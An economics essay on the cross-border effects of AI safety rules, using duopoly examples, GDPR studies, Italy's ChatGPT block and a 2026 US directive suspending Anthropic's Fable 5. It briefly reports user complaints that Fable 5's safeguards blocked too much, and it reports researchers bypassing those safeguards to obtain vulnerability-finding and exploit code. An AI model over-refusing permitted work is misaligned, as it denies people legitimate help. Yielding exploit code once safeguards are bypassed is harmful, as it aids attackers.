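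A firm can gain from a measure that costs it money if the measure hurts its competitors more, a general idea that Salop and Scheffman named in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). That doesn't happen in the table, but it can when the cost is fixed and the rival is small. Suppose the foreign developer is a weaker entrant with a unit cost of 60. It earns 44, while the home developer earns 711. If each seller then faces a compliance bill of 50, the entrant leaves the market because the bill exceeds its profit. The home developer becomes a monopolist and earns 850 after paying its own 50.

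The 10 percent cost increase in the main example is large. With a 1 percent increase, which is closer to the cost of today's paperwork, the foreign rival's profit rises by only 1.3 percent. The gain also shrinks when customers regard the two products as imperfect substitutes, as they do in the version of this competition model used in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026). If one product is half as good a substitute for the other, a 10 percent cost increase in Home raises the foreign developer's profit by 4.5 percent instead of 14. A Chinese developer whose model can't do what the leading American model does would therefore gain little from an American rule.

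Firms that use AI outside the regulated market may do better. If Home's rule raises the cost of each unit of AI sold there, a bank in Madrid pays the same as before and gains a small advantage over banks in Home. A rule on development raises the Home developer's costs on everything it sells, including in Madrid. So foreign firms that use AI should prefer that Home regulate sales, while foreign developers should prefer that it regulate development. In practice, much of the cost of testing is incurred once per model and may barely affect prices. The bank would be affected more if a model were released late or not at all.

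### Cloud hosts and shareholders

A cloud company earns money when customers run models on its machines, regardless of who trained them. In the duopoly, a rule that applies only to the home developer cuts its output by 13 percent and raises its foreign rival's by 7 percent. A host that serves only the foreign developer gains traffic, while a host that serves both loses about 3 percent. If the rule applies to every seller, all hosts lose 7 percent of their traffic.

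A ban can suddenly stop a cloud host from offering a model, as happened in June 2026. Amazon's cloud unit, AWS, said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "all users in all regions", according to LBC. But a host can run other models on the same machines, so it should lose less than the developer.

Shareholders' interests depend on what else they own. A foreign pension fund that holds only the home developer loses 25 percent of its profits when Home regulates that developer alone. A fund that owns equal parts of both developers loses about 6 percent, because the rival's gain offsets part of the loss. If the rule covers every seller, the same fund loses 13 percent. Diversified investors therefore have a reason to prefer a narrow rule, even though the home developer wants a broad one. Amazon belongs to several of these groups, since it hosts Anthropic's models,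 owns a stake in the company and competes with it.

### Firms that adapt another company's model

Many firms take a general-purpose model and adapt it for a particular use. A company in Spain might turn an American model into software that summarises doctors' notes. Both the Spanish company and the American developer can make the product safer, and a rule for one changes what the other does.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this as a game with two players. The regulator announces minimum safety levels, the model maker and the adapter agree on how to split the revenue, the model maker chooses how much safety to build in, and the adapter then decides how much to add. In their simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each side's cost is the square of what it contributes:

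model maker's payoff = s × S − m²

adapter's payoff = (1 − s) × S − (S − m)²

Here m is the safety the model maker builds in, S is the final safety of the product, and s is the model maker's share of the revenue. Without regulation and with an even split, the model maker stops at m = 0.25, because any more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The adapter adds another 0.25 for the same reason. Final safety is S = 0.50, and each side earns 0.1875.

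Now the regulator requires a final safety of at least 0.49 from the adapter and nothing from the model maker. If the split is still even and the model maker builds in no safety, the adapter can supply the whole 0.49 and still make a profit of 0.0049, so it stays in business. The model maker collects 0.245, more than the 0.1875 it earned before the rule, and the product ends up slightly less safe.

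Laufer and colleagues also let the two sides renegotiate the revenue split once they know the rule, and assume they choose the split with the highest joint payoff. The model maker then takes 88 percent of the revenue and earns 0.37, while the adapter earns nothing. Final safety is again 0.49.

A drop in final safety from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but a weaker floor can lower it further. With an even split, a floor just above 0.375 lowers final safety by a quarter. A floor below 0.375 doesn't change what the model maker chooses to do, and a floor of 0.50 or higher can't reduce safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful floor exists for every split in which both sides get a share.

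They also show that rules for both parties can leave both better off. Suppose the model maker must build in a safety level of at least 0.5 and the adapter must raise it to at least 1. Safety doubles, and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. The companies need the rule to make the adapter's promise credible. Without it, once the model maker had built in 0.5, the adapter would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the promised 0.5, and the model maker would end up with 0.125.

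This result depends on customers paying in proportion to safety. If they paid nothing for the extra safety, the two floors would cost both companies money. The regulator must also know roughly how safe the product would be without a rule, because a floor slightly below that level backfires.

Applied across borders, the game implies that a weak European rule for adapters alone could move profit from a Spanish software company to an American model maker. However, the EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models already apply, while those for high-risk applications are still to come. In a worked example with three adapters, Laufer and colleagues find that a rule for the model maker alone slightly raises the safety of all three products.

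In Tsoy's later model, minimum safety standards do not backfire. One provider sells access to its AI to several competing firms, which bear the cost when the AI gives bad legal advice or insults a customer. Both the provider and the firms can pay for more safety training, and accidents become rarer as the amount of training data grows. A minimum standard for either side never lowers total investment in safety. However, a strict standard cuts profits and could lead firms to give up the AI or the provider to leave the market.

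Tsoy attributes the difference partly to the simplified costs in the earlier game. The order of events probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards, so a provider that neglects safety has less to sell. In the earlier game, the two sides fix their shares in advance, so the provider can cut back without losing any of its share. Tsoy's order is closer to the situation of most firms that pay for a model by the word, since they can switch when a better one appears, while the earlier game is closer to that of a company locked into a long contract.

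In Tsoy's model, the provider may still invest too little in safety, because it bargains with each firm separately and receives only part of what its safety work is worth to them. The adapting firms tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its competitors, as the foreign developer did in the duopoly. However, the model leaves out catastrophic risk, so it is of little use for understanding the accidents that frontier laws mainly address.

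Whether the model maker publishes its weights also affects adapters. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines rules that give open models a legal exemption, as the EU does for some of them. Openness makes a model cheaper to adapt, but the adapter then has to run it on its own machines. In their model, makers of weaker models tend to open them at least partly so that others will improve them, while makers of strong models keep them closed and charge for access. An exemption for open models could therefore help foreign adapters most with models some way behind the frontier.

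### Evidence from European privacy law

The best evidence on firms comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It applies to companies anywhere that serve people in the EU, so it resembles the duopoly's rule for every seller. It protects personal data and has little to do with catastrophic accidents, so it can only suggest how firms would respond to an AI safety rule.

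*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares young technology companies in the EU with American ones before and after GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect. The number of weekly investment deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States, and the average deal shrank by 39.6 percent. This comparison can't show whether American start-ups gained, because the gap would widen whether investors moved money to them or just delayed investing in the EU. If money did move, the gap overstates the EU's loss. The study also covers only the first few months, when uncertainty about the law was greatest.

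Large American companies did gain ground among the suppliers that websites use for advertising, analytics and similar services. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the suppliers of more than 27,000 popular websites. One week after enforcement began, the sites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17 percent, mainly because Google and Facebook gained relative share. This roughly matches the example with the small entrant, except that the large companies that gained were based outside the EU. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers.

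In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) compared companies across dozens of countries, setting those in industries that sold a lot to the EU against those in industries that sold little. Profits at the more exposed companies fell by about 8 percent and sales by about 2 percent. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average, while the largest ones showed no significant loss. Foreign firms were therefore among both those that lost profit and those that did not lose significantly, and size seems to have mattered more than nationality. The 8 percent estimate is less certain than the pattern across company sizes, because industries that depend on Europe may also have been affected by other changes in the same years, such as a slower European economy.

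At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Italian output fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Searches for tools to get around such blocks rose at the same time.

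A fall of half is hard to believe for a chatbot that was four months old, and the same researchers later reported less dramatic results. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on more than 36,000 programmers and found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

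Investors seem to have expected the ban to hurt firms that could use AI. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian firms with high exposure to the technology did about 9 percent worse during the ban than shares in less exposed Italian firms. That is a large gap for a four-week ban. Investors may have feared that it would become permanent, or the estimate may include the effect of other news about those firms. Neither line of research measured whether French or German competitors gained. The ban shows that a country can hurt its own AI-using firms when it blocks a foreign developer.

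### The American restriction of June 2026

Unlike Italy, the US restricted foreigners' access to a developer in its own country, Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter arrived on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. Everyone, including Americans, lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic's other models stayed available.

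The order was an export control and did not regulate how Anthropic trained or tested its models. The government never published it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the order's most likely legal basis was a 2018 export-control statute, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had regularly used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but had never applied one so broadly.

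A report by Amazon researchers triggered the order. They had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code to exploit one. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls* reports that Anthropic later said several weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is correct, the order took an American product off the market while a Chinese product with the same ability remained available.

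Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Commerce dropped the licence requirement on 30 June after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, with a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. Some were probably in India, Anthropic's second-largest market, where selected government agencies and companies had recently received access, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

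No published measurement shows that a foreign developer gained customers, revenue or market share because of the order. Moonshot released Kimi K3 a few weeks after the order (Fast Company Middle East, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*), but that model and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 must both have been in development well before 12 June. Customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to an older Anthropic model or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so some of the business may have stayed with American developers. But foreign customers had fewer American alternatives because Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its newer GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

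The duopoly model gives a rough estimate of the foreign rival's gain from the 19-day shutdown. Without the home developer, the rival is a monopolist and earns a profit of 900 a year instead of 400. Over 19 days, that adds only 26, or 6.5 percent of its normal yearly profit. A permanent 10 percent increase in the home developer's costs would raise the rival's profit by about twice as much. The shutdown could still have a larger effect if it persuaded foreign customers to sign long contracts elsewhere, which would show in their renewals over the next year or two.

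### Do allied rules help Chinese developers?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, argues that Chinese firms gain. Its *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* claims that European and other allied rules take engineers and money away from American companies while Chinese competitors expand. ITIF's published supporters have included Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, so some of its funding has come from companies that these rules burden.

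ITIF reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours, the equivalent of 355 full-time engineers, complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. It also reports that American companies have paid 83 percent of all GDPR fines but provide only 10 percent of the EU's imports of information and communications services. It cites a RAND study in which Chinese language models' global market share rose from 3 to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

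These figures support the argument less than they seem to. Meta had about 74,000 employees at the end of 2024, so 355 engineers were about 0.5% of its staff. Import shares are a poor benchmark for fines, because fines depend on which companies broke the law and how large they are, and because American companies make many of their European sales through subsidiaries in Ireland. Chinese market share rose most in developing countries, where European law doesn't apply, so the release of a cheap model that anyone could download explains the rise better than European law does.

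ITIF also relies mostly on competition and privacy law. In the duopoly, a rule helps the foreign rival only if the rival escapes it. The Digital Markets Act partly meets this condition, since the EU applied it to five American companies and only one Chinese service. The AI Act does not, because it applies the same rules to Chinese and American models sold in Europe. China has its own security assessments and filings, which ITIF overlooks when it claims that Chinese companies face no comparable burden at home. It isn't clear how demanding those requirements are.

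A rule that applies equally to all companies in one market can still weaken some of them in another. Engineers who work on European compliance can't improve the product their company sells in Indonesia, where a Chinese competitor may have no European duties. The effect is slight if compliance takes up half a percent of staff, but it would grow if a rule delayed a model everywhere.

A regulated developer may also win customers because of its safety record. In Tsoy's model, firms that bear the cost of accidents will pay more for safer AI. Evidence from the car industry is less clear. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) notes that Ford promoted safety in 1956, offering seat belts for an extra $9, but gained no competitive edge. Three years later, Volvo introduced the three-point belt, let competitors use the design, and went on to build its brand around safety.

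Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 is just as mixed. Many users complained that its safeguards blocked too much, and Anthropic admits that keeping customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse had "real costs" with them. Yet the company has announced partnerships with Tata Consultancy Services and DXC Technology to bring its models to banks, airlines and other regulated industries. These buyers have more to lose from an accident than most, but the announcements don't show whether they chose Anthropic for its safety record or for the quality of its models.

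## Do foreign workers gain or lose?

A bank in New York can close its call centre in Manila and have an AI system in Virginia answer its customers. The workers in Manila lose their jobs even if no Philippine company buys AI and no investor builds a data centre in the Philippines. The two-country model left this out because it assumed that AI affects wages only where the machines are. When a firm rents its AI from abroad, a foreign safety rule can change its workers' pay by changing the price of the service or the release date of a better version.

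### From a safety rule to a foreign wage

In the duopoly, a rule that raised every AI developer's costs by 10 percent raised the price of AI by 4.4 percent. Foreign firms then decide whether to use less AI and, if they do, whether to hire more people or fewer.

Suppose firms in a small country rent all their AI from abroad, and its price rises by 4.4 percent. If AI complements workers as in the two-country model, firms rent it until the last unit earns its price. This makes the wage proportional to 1/√(price of AI), so wages fall by 2.1 percent. If AI is a perfect substitute for workers, firms won't pay a person more than they pay for AI that does the same job. The wage then equals the price of AI, so it also rises by 4.4 percent.

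The two-country model gave the opposite signs because the rule there pushed AI capital towards foreign workers, while here it makes AI more expensive for their employers. Both effects can happen at once. But a Spanish accountant faces the same competition from AI whether it runs in Madrid or Virginia, so for most office work the price of AI probably matters more than where it runs.

With today's compliance costs of around 1 percent, the price would rise by about 0.4 percent, and wages would rise or fall by less than half a percent. Delaying new models can affect wages more. If better models lower translators' pay by 8 percent a year, a rule that delays every new model by three months would leave translators earning about 2 percent more at any given date than they otherwise would, for as long as the decline lasts. Workers whose pay rises with each new model would lose in the same way. Pay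 changes little for either group if the rule delays one developer and a rival releases an equally good model on time.

### When more expensive AI doesn't bring jobs back

In the example above, firms gradually return to human labour as AI gets more expensive. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) studies a country where this may not happen because it imports all of its AI from a foreign supplier that can set its own price. The paper is about market power rather than safety, but a costly safety rule can also raise the price of AI.

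Athey and Scott Morton start with a standard trade model in which the country sells two goods at fixed world prices, and only one industry uses AI. Before AI, this industry employs relatively many unskilled workers. Moderately cheap AI replaces them, and their wages fall. At that stage, a higher AI price would help them. But very cheap AI replaces skilled workers too, so the industry's remaining workforce may again be mostly unskilled. If AI then gets more expensive, the industry shrinks and unskilled wages fall further. They call this "double harm" because cheap AI has already pushed unskilled wages below their old level, and the price increase lowers them again.

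Their main model makes this outcome more likely. Neither of its two sectors exports, so neither can grow by selling to foreigners. Firms in the first sector use only people. The second sector has many firms with slightly different products, and each adopts AI either completely or not at all. A firm that adopts AI still needs skilled workers but not unskilled ones, so its unskilled workers all have to find work in the first sector. As more of them move there, each one adds less to output and earns less.

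The AI supplier can charge a fee for each unit of use and a fixed fee for access. Athey and Scott Morton express the country's welfare with AI, relative to its welfare without AI, as

(old unit cost / new unit cost)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (income with AI / income without AI)

where α is the share of spending that goes to the AI-using sector, F is a domestic licence fee that each firm pays, φ is the foreign supplier's access fee, and σ measures how readily customers switch between products. The first term captures cheaper production. The second captures the loss of variety when the access fee keeps some firms out of the market. The third falls when fees go abroad and displaced workers earn less.

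A country can lose from a technology that works, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose α is 0.5, σ is 5, and AI cuts unit costs by 20 percent, which raises welfare by 11.8 percent. An access fee a quarter as large as the licence fee lowers welfare by 2.8 percent from that higher level. If income then falls by 10 percent, the country ends up about 2 percent worse off than before AI. Workers whose own income falls by 15 percent end up about 8 percent worse off than before AI.

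The supplier's fee is limited because firms can return to the old method. Suppose a unit of output costs 100 without AI, of which 40 goes to skilled workers and 60 to the unskilled workers AI would replace. The first firm to adopt AI would pay up to 60 for it. Once all its rivals have also adopted AI, the displaced workers' wages fall, say by 20 percent. The old method then costs only 88, so the supplier can charge at most 48. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a monopolist typically sets its fees at this limit.

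Suppose a safety rule adds 5 to the cost of supplying each unit of AI. A monopolist that already charges 48 can't pass any of this on, so its owners pay for the rule and foreign workers are unaffected. If competition has instead held the price at 20, the rule raises it to 25. The unit cost of a firm using AI then rises from 60 to 65, still far below the 88 it would be without AI, so firms rehire no one. The displaced workers now pay higher prices out of wages that AI has already reduced. Their jobs would return only if the rule made AI so expensive that firms stopped using it.

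Double harm in this model requires the AI-using sector to account for a substantial share of spending. It's most certain if employers in the other sector can easily replace unskilled workers with skilled ones. If that sector needs both in nearly fixed proportions, as a clinic needs nurses and orderlies, unskilled workers can be better off with higher fees, because the AI-using sector shrinks and releases skilled workers, who make the unskilled ones more useful. Athey and Scott Morton present the model as a guide to further research and don't estimate how common these conditions are.

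Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, reach a different result about monopoly. In their model, the country builds its own AI, firms adopt it gradually, and replaceable workers earn less as AI gets cheaper. A monopolist that charges more slows adoption, so these workers' wages fall less than they would under competition. Which model best fits a foreign worker depends on whether a somewhat higher price would make firms give some tasks back to people. A publisher that decides book by book whether to hire a translator might do so, but a company that has dismissed its call-centre staff and rewritten its procedures probably wouldn't.

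The outcome also depends on whether the displaced workers' employer exports. In *Burning the Bridge*, Levy Yeyati (2026) compares exporters with local services, such as accounting for domestic clients, in an economy where wages can fall no further and more displacement leaves people without work. When foreign AI agents take over more tasks in local services, national income always falls, because part of what local customers pay now leaves the country. Production net of imported AI, measured at constant prices, also falls unless the agents are very cheap. Levy Yeyati's thresholds for Brazil imply that an agent must cost a firm less than about 15 percent of what a person would cost for the same task to prevent this fall in production. For exporters, the threshold is about 66 percent, because lower costs let them sell more abroad. These thresholds rest on Brazil's national accounts, but Levy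 Yeyati does not observe what agents cost or how many tasks they have taken over.

Consumption can rise even when income falls, because cheaper agents lower the price of local services. Levy Yeyati assumes that firms already give agents every task that agents can do, because people cost more. A slightly higher price for agents therefore moves no tasks back to people and makes local services more expensive. Delaying new agent capabilities, however, keeps people in the remaining tasks for longer. A bookkeeper in São Paulo would gain more from a rule that postponed the next model than from one that raised the price of the current model.

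### Formal and informal jobs

About half of Latin America's workers have informal jobs, without legal protection or social insurance. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, model an economy with formal and informal firms. The formal firms export goods and use machinery, workers and imported AI. The informal firms use only labour and sell locally, and each extra worker adds less output than the last. Workers move between the two kinds of firm until wages are equal.

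Montes-Rojas and colleagues then lower the world price of AI by 1 percent. In isolation, a firm hires fewer formal workers if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1 and more if it is below 1. For the whole economy, however, the sign changes at about 1.35. Cheaper AI also lets formal firms grow and buy more machinery, which creates enough jobs to outweigh moderate displacement. If consumers readily switch between formal and informal products, the sign changes only at about 1.88. (The two-country model's threshold of 3 was for wages and came from a different formula.)

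A safety rule would make AI more expensive. Montes-Rojas and colleagues use a linear approximation, so a 1 percent price increase has effects equal and opposite to those of a 1 percent decrease. At an elasticity of 0.8, formal employment falls. At 1.5 it rises, but by only about a ninth as much. Wages fall in both cases because more expensive AI reduces the economy's income, so people spend less on informal services and informal work pays less. Workers in this economy have more to lose than to gain from a price increase.

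Nobody has estimated the elasticity directly for AI in Latin America. Montes-Rojas and colleagues consider values from 0.8 to 1.6 plausible, but the effect on formal jobs changes sign at 1.35, so even its direction is unknown. Because they model the country as a single representative household, they can't show whether a clerk who ends up selling food on the street is worse off. One of their results also looks wrong. At 0.8, cheaper AI raises both informal employment and wages, yet their welfare table shows a negative contribution from informal pay.

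The main reason their wages rise, while Athey and Scott Morton's displaced workers lose, is that formal firms can export more at a fixed world price. If firms everywhere adopt AI at the same time, they may all try to export more and push that price down. Athey and Scott Morton raise this problem, and in Levy Yeyati's model lower export prices can push wages down to their floor.

### Are workers outside the United States worse placed?

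Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *AI, Jobs, and the Rest of the World* that AI will disrupt foreign labour markets earlier and harder than the American one, while foreign governments will have less tax revenue to help workers and less power to regulate the developers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he says that countries without frontier models will by default get all of the risk and little of the benefit.

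Leicht expects more disruption abroad because he thinks Americans will adopt AI faster. A worker who uses AI well is harder to replace with an agent, and American entrepreneurs are good at creating new kinds of jobs. He gives less weight to differences in occupation.

Those differences are large, though. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combines employment data for 141 countries with estimates of how much of each occupation's work AI could speed up or take over. The resulting score ranges from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, and the share of white-collar workers explains most of the variation. Office and knowledge jobs make up 61 percent of employment in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique. The World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* also reports that jobs in low-income countries are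 less likely to be affected. So Leicht's claim is doubtful for poor countries, at least in the near term.

The claim is more plausible for rich countries with many office workers, but his reason for it needs better evidence. Murugan and colleagues found that countries with higher scores use AI more. An increase of 0.10 in the score is associated with about twelve times as much use of Anthropic's Claude per person. Luxembourg and Singapore have some of the highest scores, so their workers may well be learning to use AI as fast as Americans are. Using a chatbot also doesn't show that a worker has become harder to replace.

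National scores miss workers whose customers or relatives live elsewhere. Murugan and colleagues give the example of call centres in India and the Philippines. They say a large share of both countries' workers depend on call centres, but that can't be right for India if only 14 percent work in offices. They also look at the money migrants send home, which equals about a quarter of GDP in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador. More than 80 percent of it comes from the United States. If a Honduran cleaner in Houston loses her job because AI leads the office she cleans to close, her family in Tegucigalpa loses income too.

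Leicht's reasoning about tax revenue is mostly sound. Suppose a worker earns €100 and pays €30 in income tax, and her employer replaces her with a foreign AI agent for €50. The employer's profit rises by €50, which brings in €12.50 at a 25 percent corporate tax rate, so the government loses €17.50 and may also have to pay unemployment benefits. If the agent's developer is American, much of the profit on the €50 subscription is probably taxable abroad.

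But a foreign government could tax the subscription to an AI agent. In Levy Yeyati's model, the supplier and the firm bargain over how to split the money the agent saves. If a task costs €10 with a person and €1 to run on an agent, and each side gets half of the saving, the agent's price is €5.50. With a 20 percent tax on the purchase, the firm still pays only €5.60, while the amount the supplier receives falls to €4.67. The foreign supplier bears almost 90 percent of the tax because it has a large profit to give up and the firm can still hire a person. Leicht objects to such taxes on political grounds. He expects Washington to retaliate with trade measures or restrictions on access to AI, which is a serious obstacle even though the tax base exists.

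Leicht claims that a country that keeps AI out to save jobs may become less competitive, and that the United States may punish it for trying. European law shows that a foreign government can impose duties on American developers, but those duties concern safety and transparency, so they don't test whether Europe could slow AI down to protect jobs. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) are more hopeful, arguing that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting AI to their own economies and governments.

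### Slower development or slower adoption?

Leicht doubts that American labour policy will help foreign workers. Welfare payments, retraining and limits on the use of AI in American workplaces would protect only Americans. He makes an exception for policies that slow the development of AI itself, because models that haven't been developed can't be sold abroad either.

The first part of this claim is too strong. Leicht predicts that American companies will replace outsourced office workers with AI agents, in effect moving the work back to the United States. If so, a limit on AI in American customer service would protect call-centre workers in Manila who serve Americans. A limit that protected only jobs inside the United States wouldn't help them. Neither limit would help a Philippine accountant whose clients are local. An American limit could even hurt her if it left data centres with spare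 capacity and developers cut the price of AI abroad.

The exception for slower development holds under some conditions. The slowdown has to cover every developer that could release a comparable model soon, or the delay lasts only until a competitor catches up. It also helps mainly people whom the next model would replace. A doctor in Kenya who could treat more patients with a better model loses from the delay. The benefit is also temporary unless people use the extra time. Existing models would remain on sale during a slowdown, so workers outside the United States could catch up in using them. By Leicht's reasoning, that would make those workers harder to replace.

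Leicht considered an American slowdown unlikely because of competition with China. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for deliberately pacing frontier development, and the heads of other AI companies supported stronger safeguards. But President Trump rejected new guardrails, saying they would benefit China, according to the online magazine Social Europe. Leicht was right about the administration, but the companies' change of position makes a slowdown more plausible than when he wrote.

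### Is AI replacing workers or helping them?

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) divides forecasts of AI's effect on jobs into three camps. One expects AI to replace much white-collar work within about a decade, one expects slow change over several decades, and one expects AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. They disagree about how quickly firms can adopt AI and how quickly new work will appear.

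Tests of AI on professional work can support very different forecasts. Expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's on 83 percent of a set of tasks from a benchmark whose tasks took people about seven hours on average. On freelance projects that would take a person several days, the best system completed only about 4 percent to a professional standard. An AI that can do the shorter tasks but not the whole project is more likely to assist a freelancer than to replace her. Both results date from March 2026, and newer models have since come out.

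Results from actual workplaces are also mixed. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research by Klein Teeselink and Carey on job postings in 39 countries, one of the few studies that isn't mainly about the United States. The table lists it with other findings.

| Workers | Finding | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations | Employment down 16 percent relative to other workers | Tawil |
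| Staff of a large call centre | 15 percent more problems solved per hour with AI, and larger gains for newer staff | Murugan and colleagues |
| Jobs advertised in 39 countries | Slightly higher wages over two and a half years where AI could do the lower-skill tasks | *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* |
| Latin American workers | 2 to 5 percent of jobs at serious risk of automation, 8 to 14 percent could become more productive | Montes-Rojas and colleagues |

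The American figure comes from a November 2025 preprint by Stanford researchers. The preprint compares groups of workers, so the figure could also reflect other changes in the same occupations, such as less hiring by technology companies. The Latin American figures are estimates of what AI could do, not counts of jobs lost. The call-centre result shows that AI made people more productive, but not whether the company then needed fewer of them.

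The job-postings result fits an explanation economists have given for why the same technology raises some wages and lowers others. When AI takes over the easy parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise and pays better, but fewer people can do it. More people qualify if AI takes over the expert parts instead, and pay falls. A paralegal whose AI fills in forms could therefore gain, while a translator whose AI does the translating could end up checking its output for less money.

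Differences between countries may also come from how labour markets work. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that in one study AI interviewers replaced human ones but let firms hire and keep more staff in other roles. It expects that in countries with a small formal sector, the protected minority would gain and everyone else would lose. Women are more exposed than men in 91 percent of the countries Murugan and colleagues studied, including the Philippines, because more of them work in offices and sales. In India and Pakistan, where many women work on farms, men are more exposed.

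Murugan and colleagues consider current data insufficient to compare AI's effects on wages and jobs across countries. We therefore have no firm basis for saying whether an American safety rule would raise or lower foreign workers' pay overall. Whether pay would rise or fall probably differs between occupations within the same country.

### The same person as employee, saver and potential victim

A safety rule may raise the pay of a translator in Warsaw, even though it also raises the prices she pays for anything made with AI. With the 10 percent cost increase for all developers, her pay rises by 4.4 percent if AI is a perfect substitute for her work. If AI accounts for 3 percent of the cost of what she buys, the higher prices reduce her purchasing power by only 0.1 percent.

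A foreign worker could lose more through her pension. Developers' profits fell by 13 percent in the duopoly when the rule covered every seller. If her pension savings equal two years' pay, 5 percent of them are in AI developers, and those shares fall by the same percentage as profits, she has a one-time loss of 1.3 percent of a year's pay. A worker in a country without funded pensions loses nothing in this way. A worker close to retirement cares more about the shares than about future wages.

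As a taxpayer, she gains if the rule keeps other people in work. Suppose it saves one job in a hundred, and unemployment benefits are €40 for every €100 of former pay. With the tax figures above, the government avoids a cost of €57.50 for every €100 that the saved job pays. Covering that cost would have taken about 0.6 percent of the remaining workers' wages.

An engineer in the same city whose work AI complements loses 2.1 percent of his pay. As a consumer and saver he has the same interests as the other worker, and both are equally exposed to an accident. In the earlier example, lowering the yearly chance of a severe accident by one percentage point was worth 5 percent of a year's income to everyone, so the engineer comes out ahead if the rule lowers the chance by somewhat more than 0.4 points. With today's compliance costs he loses only about 0.2 percent of his pay, and a reduction of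 0.05 points is enough. These thresholds depend on the invented accident, but when compliance costs are low, even workers who lose pay need only a small safety benefit to come out ahead.

### What people say they want

A survey asked 24,493 people in 11 countries directly about job losses from AI. The countries were the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the four largest Nordic countries. Researchers at universities in Italy, Denmark and Britain and at a South Korean institute designed the survey, and Social Europe published the results in September 2026. Its article dates the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024 and 2025 in another, but either way people answered before the events of 2026.

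Majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from about 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in the United Kingdom. Respondents also said how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers, under three scenarios:

- Workers lose their jobs and firms make no extra profit. Support for strict regulation was highest here.
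- Workers lose their jobs and firms make more profit. Support was lower.
- Workers lose their jobs but new jobs appear as well. Support was lowest.

People apparently objected more to job losses that brought no economic gain than to layoffs that raised firms' profits. The promise of new jobs made a larger difference than profits, and it lowered the preferred level of regulation across the political spectrum. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right. When new jobs were promised, every group except the left preferred less than moderate regulation, and the left preferred slightly more than moderate.

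Support for strict workplace rules was among the highest in the United Kingdom and the United States, and tended to be lower in South Korea, Denmark and Norway. Social Europe suggests that generous unemployment insurance makes people less worried about losing a job to AI. That could explain the lower support in Denmark and Norway, although 11 countries are too few to separate the effect of insurance from the effects of other national differences.

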